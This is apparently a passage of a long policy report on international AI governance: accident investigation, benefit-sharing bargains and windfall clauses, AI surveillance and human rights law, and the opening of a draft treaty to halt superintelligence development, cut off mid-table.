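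Aircraft failures are also hard to miss. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight software responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing their noses down. Within days of the second crash, governments around the world had grounded the model. By contrast, if an AI purchasing agent made a bad deal in one of every 200 contracts, a company that signed 10,000 contracts would lose money on about 50 of them and might never find out why.

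The 737 MAX also shows the risk of accepting other countries' certificates. The American regulator approved the aircraft after leaving much of the certification work to Boeing, and most other regulators relied on its judgement. With AI, the same mistake could spread faster, because a faulty update can reach thousands of companies in an hour. But the developer can often withdraw the update just as quickly, whereas American regulators did not let the 737 MAX carry passengers again until November 2020.

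### Whether standards would spread without a treaty

If states and companies already want to use the same standards, they may not need a legal obligation to do so. In 2024, Anthropic published a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year without any government making them. The International Organization for Standardization has published more than 24,500 standards, and companies follow most of them because customers expect it. ICANN, a private non-profit that manages the internet's domain name system, was created without a treaty.

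Reliability standards can spread through markets too. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies wood from well-managed forests, and buyers will pay more for it. Laws in large markets can also spread abroad. Trager and colleagues note that the European Union's data protection law has influenced company policies and legislation in at least 120 countries. The EU's AI law could have a similar effect if developers find it cheaper to sell one version everywhere than to make a separate one for Europe. Even the certification plan wouldn't strictly need a treaty, because countries could adopt its import rules separately.

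*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes private certifiers that a government authorises and supervises. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Several certifiers would compete, so they could try different methods and adapt faster than a single regulator. Ball also wants them to oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because the models change too often.

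Ball's plan addresses the problem of speed well, but it creates other problems. Certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, which is why he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. A foreign victim also has no influence over the government that supervises the certifier. If an American law protected a developer from lawsuits in American courts, a bank in Barbados might find it harder to recover its losses, however good the certifier was.

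Common formats and most technical standards therefore fail the third of the five conditions for a binding rule, because voluntary action can supply them. Accident investigation is different. If a crane in Mombasa kills a dockworker, Kenyan investigators may need records that an American developer holds, but they can't force the company to hand them over. Kenya could ban the company's agents, but the port might suffer more from the ban than the company would. Companies also face a dilemma rather than a coordination game when deciding whether to disclose their failures, since one that publishes its own while its competitors hide theirs may lose customers.

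A binding rule could require the developer's government to make the company preserve records of serious accidents and give investigators the relevant parts. The government would also have to share the findings with other countries. A refusal to hand over records would be easy to notice, because investigators would have asked for them and received nothing. The rule would be much less burdensome than a limit on AI development, although governments would need to protect trade secrets and private data.

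Nicholas Decker's comparison between alignment and aviation safety supports such a rule. Engineers could learn from crashes in other countries partly because governments had agreed to investigate them and share the results. An optimist who expects AI to become reliable in the same way has good reason to want the same duty for AI. That duty would probably exclude military systems, since the Chicago Convention doesn't apply to military aircraft and few militaries would share their records with other countries.

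## Benefit-sharing as a bargain and as a duty

Common standards would make AI agents safer to buy, but many people still couldn't afford them. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, as Dennis, Manning and colleagues point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). Prices may fall and markets may spread AI anyway. Benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to spread AI's gains to other countries faster or more widely than markets would.

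There are two arguments for sharing the benefits of AI. One is that sharing is a bargain in which countries accept limits on AI in exchange for access or money. The other is that sharing is a duty, which justice requires even if the recipients offer nothing in return. Neither argument depends on alignment being hard, and someone who expects controllable AI to produce enormous wealth should think there is more to share.

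The two arguments can also conflict. A bargain works only if a country that refuses it gets less, but a duty to share benefits also covers the people of that country.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an earlier bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons accept limits in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Members that can help others use this technology also promise to do so.

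Apart from a few serious cases of cheating, the states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to build them. The promise they received in return, of access to peaceful nuclear technology, has worked moderately well. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps poorer countries use radiation to treat cancer and breed better crops. But supplier countries restrict sales of equipment for enriching uranium, because it can also make material for a bomb. In 2008 they agreed to allow civilian nuclear sales to India, which had never joined the treaty and kept its weapons. Members without weapons could reasonably ask what they had gained by not building them.

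The nuclear powers' record on disarmament is worse. Nine countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). At the treaty's review conference in spring 2026, the five recognised nuclear powers forced the removal from the draft of a call for them to begin disarmament talks, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The conference still failed to agree on a text, for the third time in a row. Iran had objected when the draft dropped a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites, the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports.

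Every member except North Korea has nevertheless stayed, probably in part because each is safer if its neighbours have no nuclear weapons. A treaty can therefore survive when the stronger side only partly keeps its promises, as long as the weaker side also benefits from the limits themselves.

### What the leading AI countries could offer

In a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis and colleagues list three things to share: the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and money. They also find three motives for sharing. Some people want poorer countries to grow faster, others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate technology in their own way, and governments want allies, markets or support for their rules.

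Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, concentrates on what the United States could gain by sharing. He adds security guarantees and "seats at the table", such as a role in deciding how to test new models. The main options differ in how easily the giver can take them back:

| Offer | Can the giver take it back? | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A share of AI profits or tax revenue | It can stop future payments | The payments never come |
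| Access to a model on the giver's servers | Yes, at any time | The recipient becomes dependent |
| Chips for the recipient's own data centres | Not easily | The recipient trains dangerous models |
| Copies of model weights | No | Thieves or the recipient misuse them |
| Protection in a war | Yes | The protector doesn't come |

Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, which changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. Paying for hospitals is benefit-sharing, while handing over the weights of the best model or a veto on its use is power-sharing. He admits the line is blurry, since a large enough payment also makes a country more powerful. The distinction matters for China, which would be unlikely to stop developing advanced AI in return for cheap subscriptions. It might want a share of control that the United States couldn't withdraw.

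Countries without leading AI companies would probably accept less. In Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, members of a coalition regulate AI at home, keep dangerous systems from spreading and receive benefits that compensate for the burden. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI for people the market neglects. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes much further by proposing that one international body develop the most advanced AI. All signatories would share the gains, even those without access to its research.

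### When a payment makes joining worthwhile

Suppose the leading AI countries ask another country to require safeguards on its AI models and stop companies from publishing dangerous ones. In this invented example, complying costs the country 6 units, mostly in lost business, and brings a safety benefit worth 1. It will agree if the leading countries offer a payment worth at least 5. They gain 8 if it agrees, so any payment between 5 and 8 leaves both sides better off.

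But the country may doubt that the payment will come. If $p$ is the chance that it does, $t$ is its value, $b$ is the country's own safety gain and $c$ is the cost of joining, the country joins when

$$p\,t+b\ge c$$

At a 50% chance, the payment has to be worth 10, which is more than the leading countries would gain. If they mean to pay, they won't promise more than 8, so a deal requires $p$ to be at least 5/8, or 62.5%.

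The benefits offered for joining also have to leave the country better off than it would be if it stayed out. Suppose it already uses free open-weight models worth 3 to it, and the leading countries offer reliable access to better models worth 7. Joining would leave it with 7 + 1 − 6 = 2, which is less than 3, so it stays out.

The leading countries could change its mind by cutting off the free models. Staying out would then be worth nothing, and the country would join for 2, although it had 3 before anyone made an offer. Dennis and colleagues warn of this kind of coercion, in which powerful states restrict trade in a technology and then offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for concessions. A signature therefore doesn't prove that a bargain is fair. (There can be good reasons to restrict dangerous models, but the country is still worse off unless someone compensates it.)

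Bargains can also reward threats. If the leading countries pay more to countries with risky AI programmes, other countries have a reason to start one. Justen lists this among the dangers of his approach. Paying every country that accepts the limits, according to a published formula, would weaken that incentive, but it would also mean paying many countries that were never going to build anything dangerous.

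### Why promises of future wealth are hard to believe

Rich countries have long had a UN target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. Dennis and colleagues therefore expect poorer countries to be sceptical of promises about AI. No international court can force a rich country's parliament to approve a payment.

AI makes the problem worse because the promised sums could grow very large. Suppose a leading country promises a fixed share of its AI revenue, and would lose trade and trust worth 5 if it broke the promise. This year it owes only 1, so it pays. Ten years later it owes 20, so it does better by stopping. The penalty may also matter less to a country that is far ahead, as with promises not to dominate others. Justen warns that other countries might refuse a deal with a country approaching a decisive strategic advantage, even if that country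 were sincere.

Before that point, Justen suggests ratified treaties, small reversible steps by both sides, and deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks the agreement. China, for example, might pause part of its AI programme rather than dismantle it, so that it could restart if the United States stopped sharing benefits.

The leading countries could also pay early. Dennis and colleagues discuss an international fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends. If the fund bought the shares now, the recipients wouldn't have to rely on politicians to be generous in 2040. They would still have to trust the governments of the countries where the companies operate not to freeze the shares, as Western governments and their allies froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022.

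The Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries is a better model for an AI bargain. Rich members contribute to it every three years, and it pays the extra costs that poorer countries incur by complying. Each side can soon see whether the other is keeping its promises, and neither has to rely on a forecast of distant profits.

### Grounds for a duty to share

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They accept that inventors may deserve more than others, and reject only the claim that inventors may keep all the benefits. They begin with the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family of London kept secret for more than three generations while women died in childbirth. Volvo, by contrast, let every carmaker use its 1959 seat belt without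 paying royalties. The comparison supports the modest principle that anyone who can do enormous good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Whether sharing AI would require only a little sacrifice depends on how much is shared and on whether companies would still invest.

One argument for sharing AI's benefits is that companies make AI from things that belong to everyone, and whoever exploits such things must share the proceeds. The clearest legal precedent is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which calls the minerals of the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind". A company from a rich country that wants to explore for metal nodules must offer two sites of equal estimated value, and an international authority reserves one for itself or for poorer countries.

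At first, the convention also obliged mining companies to sell their technology to the authority's own mining enterprise and to developing countries. The United States and other industrial countries refused to join on those terms, and in 1994 governments dropped the obligation. The United States still hasn't joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. This history is a discouraging precedent for a treaty that would force companies to hand over AI technology.

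The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because people made AI models and nobody made the seabed's minerals. Mining leaves fewer minerals for everyone else, whereas a company can use inherited knowledge such as Newton's laws or Boole's logic without depleting it. The heritage argument applies better to the metals in the chips, but most of those come from mines in countries that already claim them.

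The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh develop this right into an argument with three premises: people have a right to what they need for a minimally decent life, such as basic health care and schooling; AI may become the best feasible way to provide some of these things; and if a person's own state can't provide them, the duty passes to others who can.

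Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the second premise isn't generally true yet. A village clinic may need a nurse and antibiotics more than it needs a chatbot. The argument also gives people no further claim once they have what they need.

**Data and labour.** A third argument starts from the premise that people who contribute to a joint product deserve a fair return. Developers train AI on text and images that people around the world have made. They also rely on miners, teachers, power workers and taxpayers. On this argument, wages and taxes haven't repaid all of these people fairly, so they have a claim to more.

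Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, argued that people don't owe payment for benefits that others thrust upon them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies gather knowledge on an industrial scale to make money, rather than receiving it passively. That is a good answer, but it doesn't show that everyone contributed, and they concede that small children and remote islanders are difficult cases. They propose paying everyone because nobody can trace each contribution. Yet a rough estimate would probably give more to people in rich countries, who write a large share of the text online. Contribution is therefore a better reason to pay authors and miners than to help the world's poorest people.

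**Equality across borders.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, and if AI can narrow the gap, people who control AI have a reason to use it that way. This argument supports sharing AI's benefits until people are equal, regardless of who contributed to AI or who caused the poverty. It requires the controversial premise that strangers have a duty to reduce unfairness that nobody caused.

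AI could also make poor countries poorer. A call centre in Manila may close because its foreign customers switch to AI agents, and the profits go to shareholders in California. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warn that AI could reverse developing countries' gains from world trade. People who lose their livelihoods to AI have a stronger complaint than people who merely fail to gain from it, although most countries don't normally compensate foreigners when a new technology replaces their exports.

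### Whether justice stops at the border

The main philosophical reply is that people owe equality only to their fellow citizens. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that demands for economic equality arise among people who live under the same state, because that state makes laws in their name and forces them to obey. On this view, Americans owe humanitarian help to starving people abroad, but they don't owe Kenyans the same prospects as other Americans. John Rawls similarly thought that rich societies' duty to help poor ones ends once the poor ones can sustain decent institutions.

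Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the world economy resembles a state in some ways. Countries cooperate through trade, international rules come with sanctions, and nobody can realistically opt out. Nagel's defenders can answer that trade rules leave each government to run its own taxes, schools and courts, which affect people's lives far more directly.

The disagreement has little bearing on what governments should do now, because governments fall short of both standards. About one in ten people live on less than $3 a day. Giving 800 million people $3 a day would cost about $880 billion a year, or roughly 0.7% of world output. Someone who agrees with Nagel could support a transfer of that size as humanitarian help. The disagreement would matter if AI made everyone moderately comfortable and a few countries very rich. Nagel could then accept the gap between those countries and the rest, which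 an egalitarian would reject.

### When AI knowledge is a public good

Advocates of sharing often call AI safety or AI knowledge a global public good. In the strict sense, a public good has two properties: one person's use leaves no less for others, and nobody can practically stop people from using it. Some parts of AI have both properties and others don't:

| | Does use leave less for others? | Can the owner exclude people? | Strict public good? |
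| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A published test for dangerous biological abilities | No | No | Yes |
| The same test kept secret by a company | No | Yes | No |
| A model running on a company's servers | Yes, when its chips are busy | Yes | No |
| An open-weight model that anyone can download | No | Hardly | Nearly |
| A lower risk of pandemics | No | No | Yes |

If all AI were controllable, research on making it obey would have succeeded, but research on detecting misuse would still be valuable. A company that funds and publishes research on misuse bears the whole cost, while its competitors get much of the benefit. Companies may therefore do too little of it, which is a good reason for governments to pay for it together.

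Published research is a weak incentive to join an agreement, however, because countries that refuse get it too. The leading countries can bargain only with things they can withhold, such as money, chips or access to their servers. A public good in this sense can also be harmful. A downloadable model that helps people make weapons is as much a public good as one that helps people diagnose malaria.

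### Sharing capability without spreading misuse

The nuclear precedent shows that sharing can defeat the purpose of a bargain. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Justen notes that the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which spread civilian nuclear technology, may also have contributed to proliferation.

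With AI, the giver can let others use a model without handing over the model itself. Justen suggests offering models one to three generations old, filtering dangerous answers, monitoring customers and limiting the models to particular uses such as health care. Dennis and colleagues favour starting with digital infrastructure and specialised tools for medicine or farming, which carry less risk than general models.

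These precautions make the offer less valuable to countries that want independence. A health ministry that depends on a monitored foreign server has to trust a foreign government with its patients' records, and that government can cut off access during a dispute. Sharing money instead avoids both problems, and a country can spend it on nurses if it needs them more than AI. But money can't replace access if AI becomes essential and the leading countries won't sell it.

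Some sharing could also intensify competition. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which a lagging country decides to race once technology transfers bring it close enough to the leader. This is another reason for rivals to share cash or finished services rather than chips and training methods.

### Aid, pledges or law

Existing programmes are small. In 2023 Britain, the United States, Canada and other donors announced £80 million (about $100 million) for AI development in Africa. In 2024 the United States pledged another $100 million for an international partnership on access to AI. Each sum is about a tenth of what a company may spend on computing power for a single training run by 2027, according to an estimate that Dennis and colleagues cite.

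China made "shared benefits" a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and promised poorer countries help with infrastructure and AI services. It has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, as the World Internet Conference notes. The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on helping countries build AI skills and institutions, and Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global AI fund. His report to the Assembly on how to fund this work covered only voluntary contributions.

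Companies could promise money instead. Under the windfall clause proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, AI developers would commit in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. As a made-up example, suppose a company had to give away 20% of its annual profits above $1.2 trillion, which is about 1% of world output. A company that made $1 trillion would owe nothing, and one that made $2 trillion would owe $160 billion. That is $20 for each person on Earth, or about $230 for each of the nearly 700 million people whom Dennis and colleagues count as extremely poor.

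Such a promise is easy to make before the profits exist. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap in 2025 when it restructured to attract investment. A company could make a windfall clause enforceable under domestic contract law, which would be more reliable than an informal promise and wouldn't require a treaty. But competitors that refused to sign would keep all their profits and might find it easier to raise money.

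Governments that sincerely want to help face a similar problem. Suppose two rich countries each value a dollar of help for poor people at 60 cents, whoever pays it. Neither gives alone, because it would lose 40 cents on every dollar. If both give a dollar, each pays $1 for help it values at $1.20. So even among donors who care, a binding agreement to contribute could meet the third of the five conditions for a binding rule, which is that voluntary action isn't enough.

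Checking whether a country has paid is easy, but enforcing payment is much harder. UN members are legally required to fund the UN budget and can lose their General Assembly votes if they fall two years behind, yet the United States owed more than a billion dollars in 2025. Strict obligations can also deter countries from joining. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* contrasts the Kyoto Protocol's binding emissions targets, which probably discouraged the United States and others, with the Paris Agreement, under which more than 190 parties choose their own targets and have no legal duty to meet them. An AI fund on the Paris model would attract many signatories but might raise little money.

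International law already contains a general duty to share. The 1966 covenant on economic and social rights, which binds more than 170 states, recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress and calls for international cooperation. It doesn't say how much any country must give, and the United States has never ratified it. Draft AI treaties are hardly more demanding. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require states to "collaborate in good-faith" on distributing AI's benefits, but a government could meet that requirement for years without making any payments.

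A more useful clause would tie contributions to the limits that poorer countries accept. If a treaty banned them from publishing or downloading certain models, it could also require the leading AI countries to pay for safe alternatives. If the payments stopped, the ban would no longer apply to the poorer countries. The leading countries would therefore have a selfish reason to keep paying for as long as they wanted the ban. People in countries with nothing to bargain with would still depend on ordinary aid, however strong their moral claim.

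## Human rights and AI surveillance

The right to share in scientific progress is only one of the human rights that states have promised to respect. Others limit what a government may do to the people it rules, and obedient AI would make violating them much cheaper. The argument for a binding rule has three steps:

1. AI that follows orders lets a government watch, sort and punish people at low cost.
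2. States already owe people privacy, fair treatment and freedom of expression.
3. Those duties are so general that governments can dispute what they require of AI, so states should spell this out in binding rules.

Better alignment doesn't prevent the harm done by a face recognition system that correctly identifies everyone at a demonstration. Unlike a system that mistakes a shopper for a thief, it harms people by working correctly.

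### What it costs to watch everyone

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16.4 million people, or one for every 180, and a large network of informers. Even so, it could follow only some people closely. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system could read everything a person writes in a day for one cent. Reading everyone's messages would then cost about $60 million a year, or roughly $660 for each Stasi employee. Using the system would also remove the chance that an employee might warn a friend whose name was on a list.

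Obedient AI agents could rank people by loyalty and refuse passports or jobs to those at the bottom. Rulers who didn't use AI to seize power could also benefit from this. An elected government, for example, could use the same system against journalists.

### Evidence from China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities suppress unrest. They combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area.

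Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so comparing places with and without it would be misleading. The economists instead used changes in the weather, which make people more likely to protest on some days than on others. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less. The economists also found that companies with police contracts went on to develop more products and were more likely to export them.

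The incidents come from a database of news reports, so some of the decline could reflect protests that nobody reported. The study is good evidence that one kind of AI surveillance reduced protest in one country. But it ends before governments had capable language models, so it doesn't measure how much more today's systems would reduce protest.

Leaked documents from Xinjiang, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, show how sorting people by their data can lead to punishment. In one week of June 2017, a police data platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to "education and training" and put another 706 in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police used with the platform and found that some of its rules were crude, such as flagging people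 who used too much electricity. The case therefore shows more about what a government may do with a list of suspects than about advanced AI.

### The duties that already exist

The main general treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which has more than 170 parties. It prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and protects free expression, peaceful assembly and equality before the law. States may restrict expression for reasons such as national security, but only by law and only where necessary. States must also give people whose rights are violated an effective remedy.

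The duties in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights apply to AI, although the covenant doesn't mention it. A government that wants to identify everyone at a demonstration needs a legal basis and a good reason, and it has to explain why a less intrusive method wouldn't work. But the covenant's terms "arbitrary" and "necessary" leave a lot of room for argument. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but maintains that it owes these duties only to people on its own territory.

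### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and to protect privacy, equality and democratic processes (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must also assess the risks of AI systems before and during their use.

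The remedies are more specific. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that the system and its use are documented. People affected by an AI-based decision must get enough information to contest it and be able to complain to an authority. For example, if police software put a student on a watch list, she could use these rules to find out why and challenge the decision, provided she knew about the list and the national security exemption didn't apply.

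The convention doesn't ban any particular practice. Its preamble opposes using AI for repression through arbitrary surveillance and censorship, but each party only has to "assess the need" for a ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

**Private companies.** The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state must declare whether it will apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the same duties, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act. According to an explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024), the other measures may be voluntary, so a state could meet a binding duty by encouraging companies to sign a pledge.

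Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows that early drafts covered private companies directly and gave people a right to human review, but negotiators had dropped both provisions by July 2023. She argues that the abstract wording doesn't necessarily weaken the remaining duties, because states still have to meet human rights standards, and that the convention's principles could help develop those standards. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law is less hopeful. SecurityWeek quotes her as saying that the convention's principles and obligations are so broad and "fraught with caveats" that whether they can be enforced effectively is seriously doubtful.

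States needn't apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence. The explanatory report says that the convention still applies to ordinary policing and that security agencies must still obey other human rights law. But governments that spy on their critics usually say they are protecting national security, so the exemption weakens the convention where people most need its protection.

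Each party to the convention must have an independent body with enough power and money to check compliance. Each party must also report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention creates no court or inspectorate, and a party can leave with little more than three months' notice.

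The convention also isn't in force yet. On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU isn't a member state. It therefore still needed at least four more, and would take effect three to four months after the last of them.

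### How the EU's AI Act differs

The AI Act names practices that companies and public bodies may not engage in, and these bans have applied since February 2025:

| | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act | 1966 covenant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has duties | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Companies and public bodies that sell or use AI in the EU | More than 170 states |
| What it prohibits | No named practice | Harmful social scoring, mass scraping of faces for recognition databases, most live face recognition by police in public | Arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy |
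| National security | Exempt from the convention | Exempt if it is the system's only purpose | Can justify some limits on rights |
| After a breach | National complaints, talks between states | Fines on companies of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Experts can find a violation but can't enforce their view |
| Exports | No specific rule | No ban on sales for use only outside the EU | No specific rule |

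The AI Act lets police use live face recognition to look for a kidnapped child, prevent an imminent attack or find a suspect in a serious crime, usually with advance permission from a court or an independent authority. These exceptions keep some of the technology's benefits. They also make a violation easier to prove, because an investigator can ask who gave permission and for what.

EU Monitor confirms that the convention and the AI Act both exclude national security. A treaty that copied only the Act's bans would therefore have the same gap. To close it, the treaty would need to require security agencies to get independent permission too.

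### Why other countries have a say

Most of the harm from AI surveillance happens inside one country, so it seems to fail the second of the five conditions for a binding rule, that the harm crosses borders. If a government reads its own citizens' messages, people in neighboring countries may be no worse off.

One answer is that requiring harm across borders is too strict for human rights. The 1984 Convention against Torture binds states in how they treat prisoners in their own police stations, and few people think it should protect only foreigners. After the Second World War, states accepted that basic rights belong to people everywhere, and each party to the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a legal interest in whether the others comply. Anyone who accepts this argument can support a treaty on domestic surveillance without evidence of cross-border harm, but there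 are two kinds of such evidence for those who don't.

In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies had supplied it to 63 countries and American companies to 32. His count is old and doesn't separate abuse from lawful policing. "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI", a later working paper by the same economists as the Chinese study, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. It didn't find this pattern in AI exports from the United States.

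A country that refuses to sell AI surveillance systems may achieve nothing by acting alone. If a French company turns down a police contract worth €50 million and a competitor elsewhere takes it, France loses the money and demonstrators are no safer. Existing cooperation is mostly voluntary. For example, more than twenty governments endorsed a voluntary code of conduct on export controls and human rights in 2023. In 2021 the UN human rights office recommended suspending both the sale and the use of high-risk AI systems, as Hickok and colleagues note, but its recommendations aren't binding.

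The EU's law on torture equipment suggests a better model. It bans exports of goods whose only practical use is torture or execution, and requires licences for some goods that also have legitimate uses. Exporting countries could agree to ban sales of software designed to rank people by political loyalty, and to license ordinary face recognition according to the buyer. Large camera networks leave contracts and shipping records that outsiders can check. But these controls would not stop a government from downloading an open-weight model and using it to read intercepted messages, because no sale takes place.

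Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 1,219 physical attacks, abductions, deportations and similar acts by governments against people abroad between 2014 and 2024. It didn't measure the role of AI, but AI can help governments find their targets. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose users, probably in China, had used ChatGPT to work on a surveillance tool. The users claimed that the tool monitored social media for protests in Western countries and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI couldn't verify this. If a government tracks an exile in Berlin, Germany has a reason to object. A treaty could ban states from tracking exiles abroad and require them to make companies on their territory investigate credible reports that customers are doing so.

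### Whether the worst offenders will join

China and Russia haven't signed the Council of Europe's convention and currently can't, so it doesn't directly protect people in Xinjiang. Only the organisation's members, the EU and the countries that took part in the drafting may sign. After the convention enters into force, other countries can join only by invitation, which requires the parties' unanimous consent.

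Binding rules without China could still protect people in the countries that join. Feldstein found AI surveillance in about half of the advanced democracies, and a law already in place gives judges and officials grounds to resist a less scrupulous government later. Members could also refuse to buy cameras from companies that supply repressive police forces. This would put pressure on Chinese exporters that want to sell in Europe, though less on those that earn most of their money from the Chinese state. An export ban without China would mostly stop democracies from taking part in repression, which is worthwhile but achieves much less than preventing repression would.

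### Whether existing law is enough

The explanatory report states that the convention isn't meant to create new human rights obligations, so a critic can ask why anyone needs it. Courts have already ruled on AI surveillance without it. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political protester. Police identified him with facial recognition, and a court fined him. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

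The court reached that judgment without an AI treaty, but only almost four years after the fine, when the Council of Europe had already expelled Russia. Glukhin's case supports rules that take effect before police use a system, such as a requirement to get permission from an independent body and a public record of what the police have bought. General human rights law is better suited to condemning abuse afterwards. Neither kind of rule would have done much to restrain a government that was willing to ignore both.

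If the critic is right, states may not need another treaty on domestic surveillance. The gap for exports would remain, because neither the covenant nor the convention has a specific rule on selling these systems.

### Whether enforcing AI treaties would add surveillance

A treaty meant to stop misuse can also threaten privacy. A duty to watch for AI-enabled hacking, for example, would encourage companies to read customers' conversations and keep records of them. A government could then demand the records to find its critics. The UN cybercrime convention already raises this problem. Its parties can ask each other for electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish political speech that severely. A state may refuse a request if it has good reason to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, but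 this safeguard works only if the state recognizes that purpose.

Verifying a halt to AI development could be more intrusive still. Rules on government surveillance would be less intrusive to verify, because inspectors would mainly examine what police forces buy and how they use it. If another treaty requires companies to monitor their customers, it should limit what they record, make them delete the records after a fixed time, and require police to get a court order to see them. Those limits would protect everyone else's privacy but make some criminals harder to catch.

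### Whether states already have a duty to regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible. They conclude that the right to life requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

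The argument as presented depends on the risk of extinction from the control and alignment problems, so it loses its main factual premise if all AI is controllable. A narrower version survives, because states must also protect people's lives from foreseeable threats by other people. Nobody knows how much AI helps someone make a biological weapon, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions, so the risk is still uncertain and the harm irreversible.

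This version also has weaknesses. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. A duty to take precautions also doesn't specify which ones, so a government could claim to have met it by screening DNA orders without regulating AI models.

The argument adds little to the case against surveillance, where the main rights at stake are privacy and free expression. People can object to what the police did to Glukhin without relying on a principle about uncertain future harm.

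## Whether these reasons support the treaty that pessimists want

A government could want a binding ban on exporting surveillance software without wanting a binding worldwide halt to building more capable AI, or the reverse. Many alignment pessimists want the halt. It relies on a capability cap, which is a limit on the computing power or abilities of the AI systems that anyone may build. Most of the rules considered so far instead concern what people do with AI.

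### A draft treaty to halt AI development

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The text defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An obedient system with that ability also fits the definition, so the treaty's ban would apply even if all AI were controllable.

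The limits on training depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses:

| Operations used to train a new model | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | Anyone may proceed without approval |
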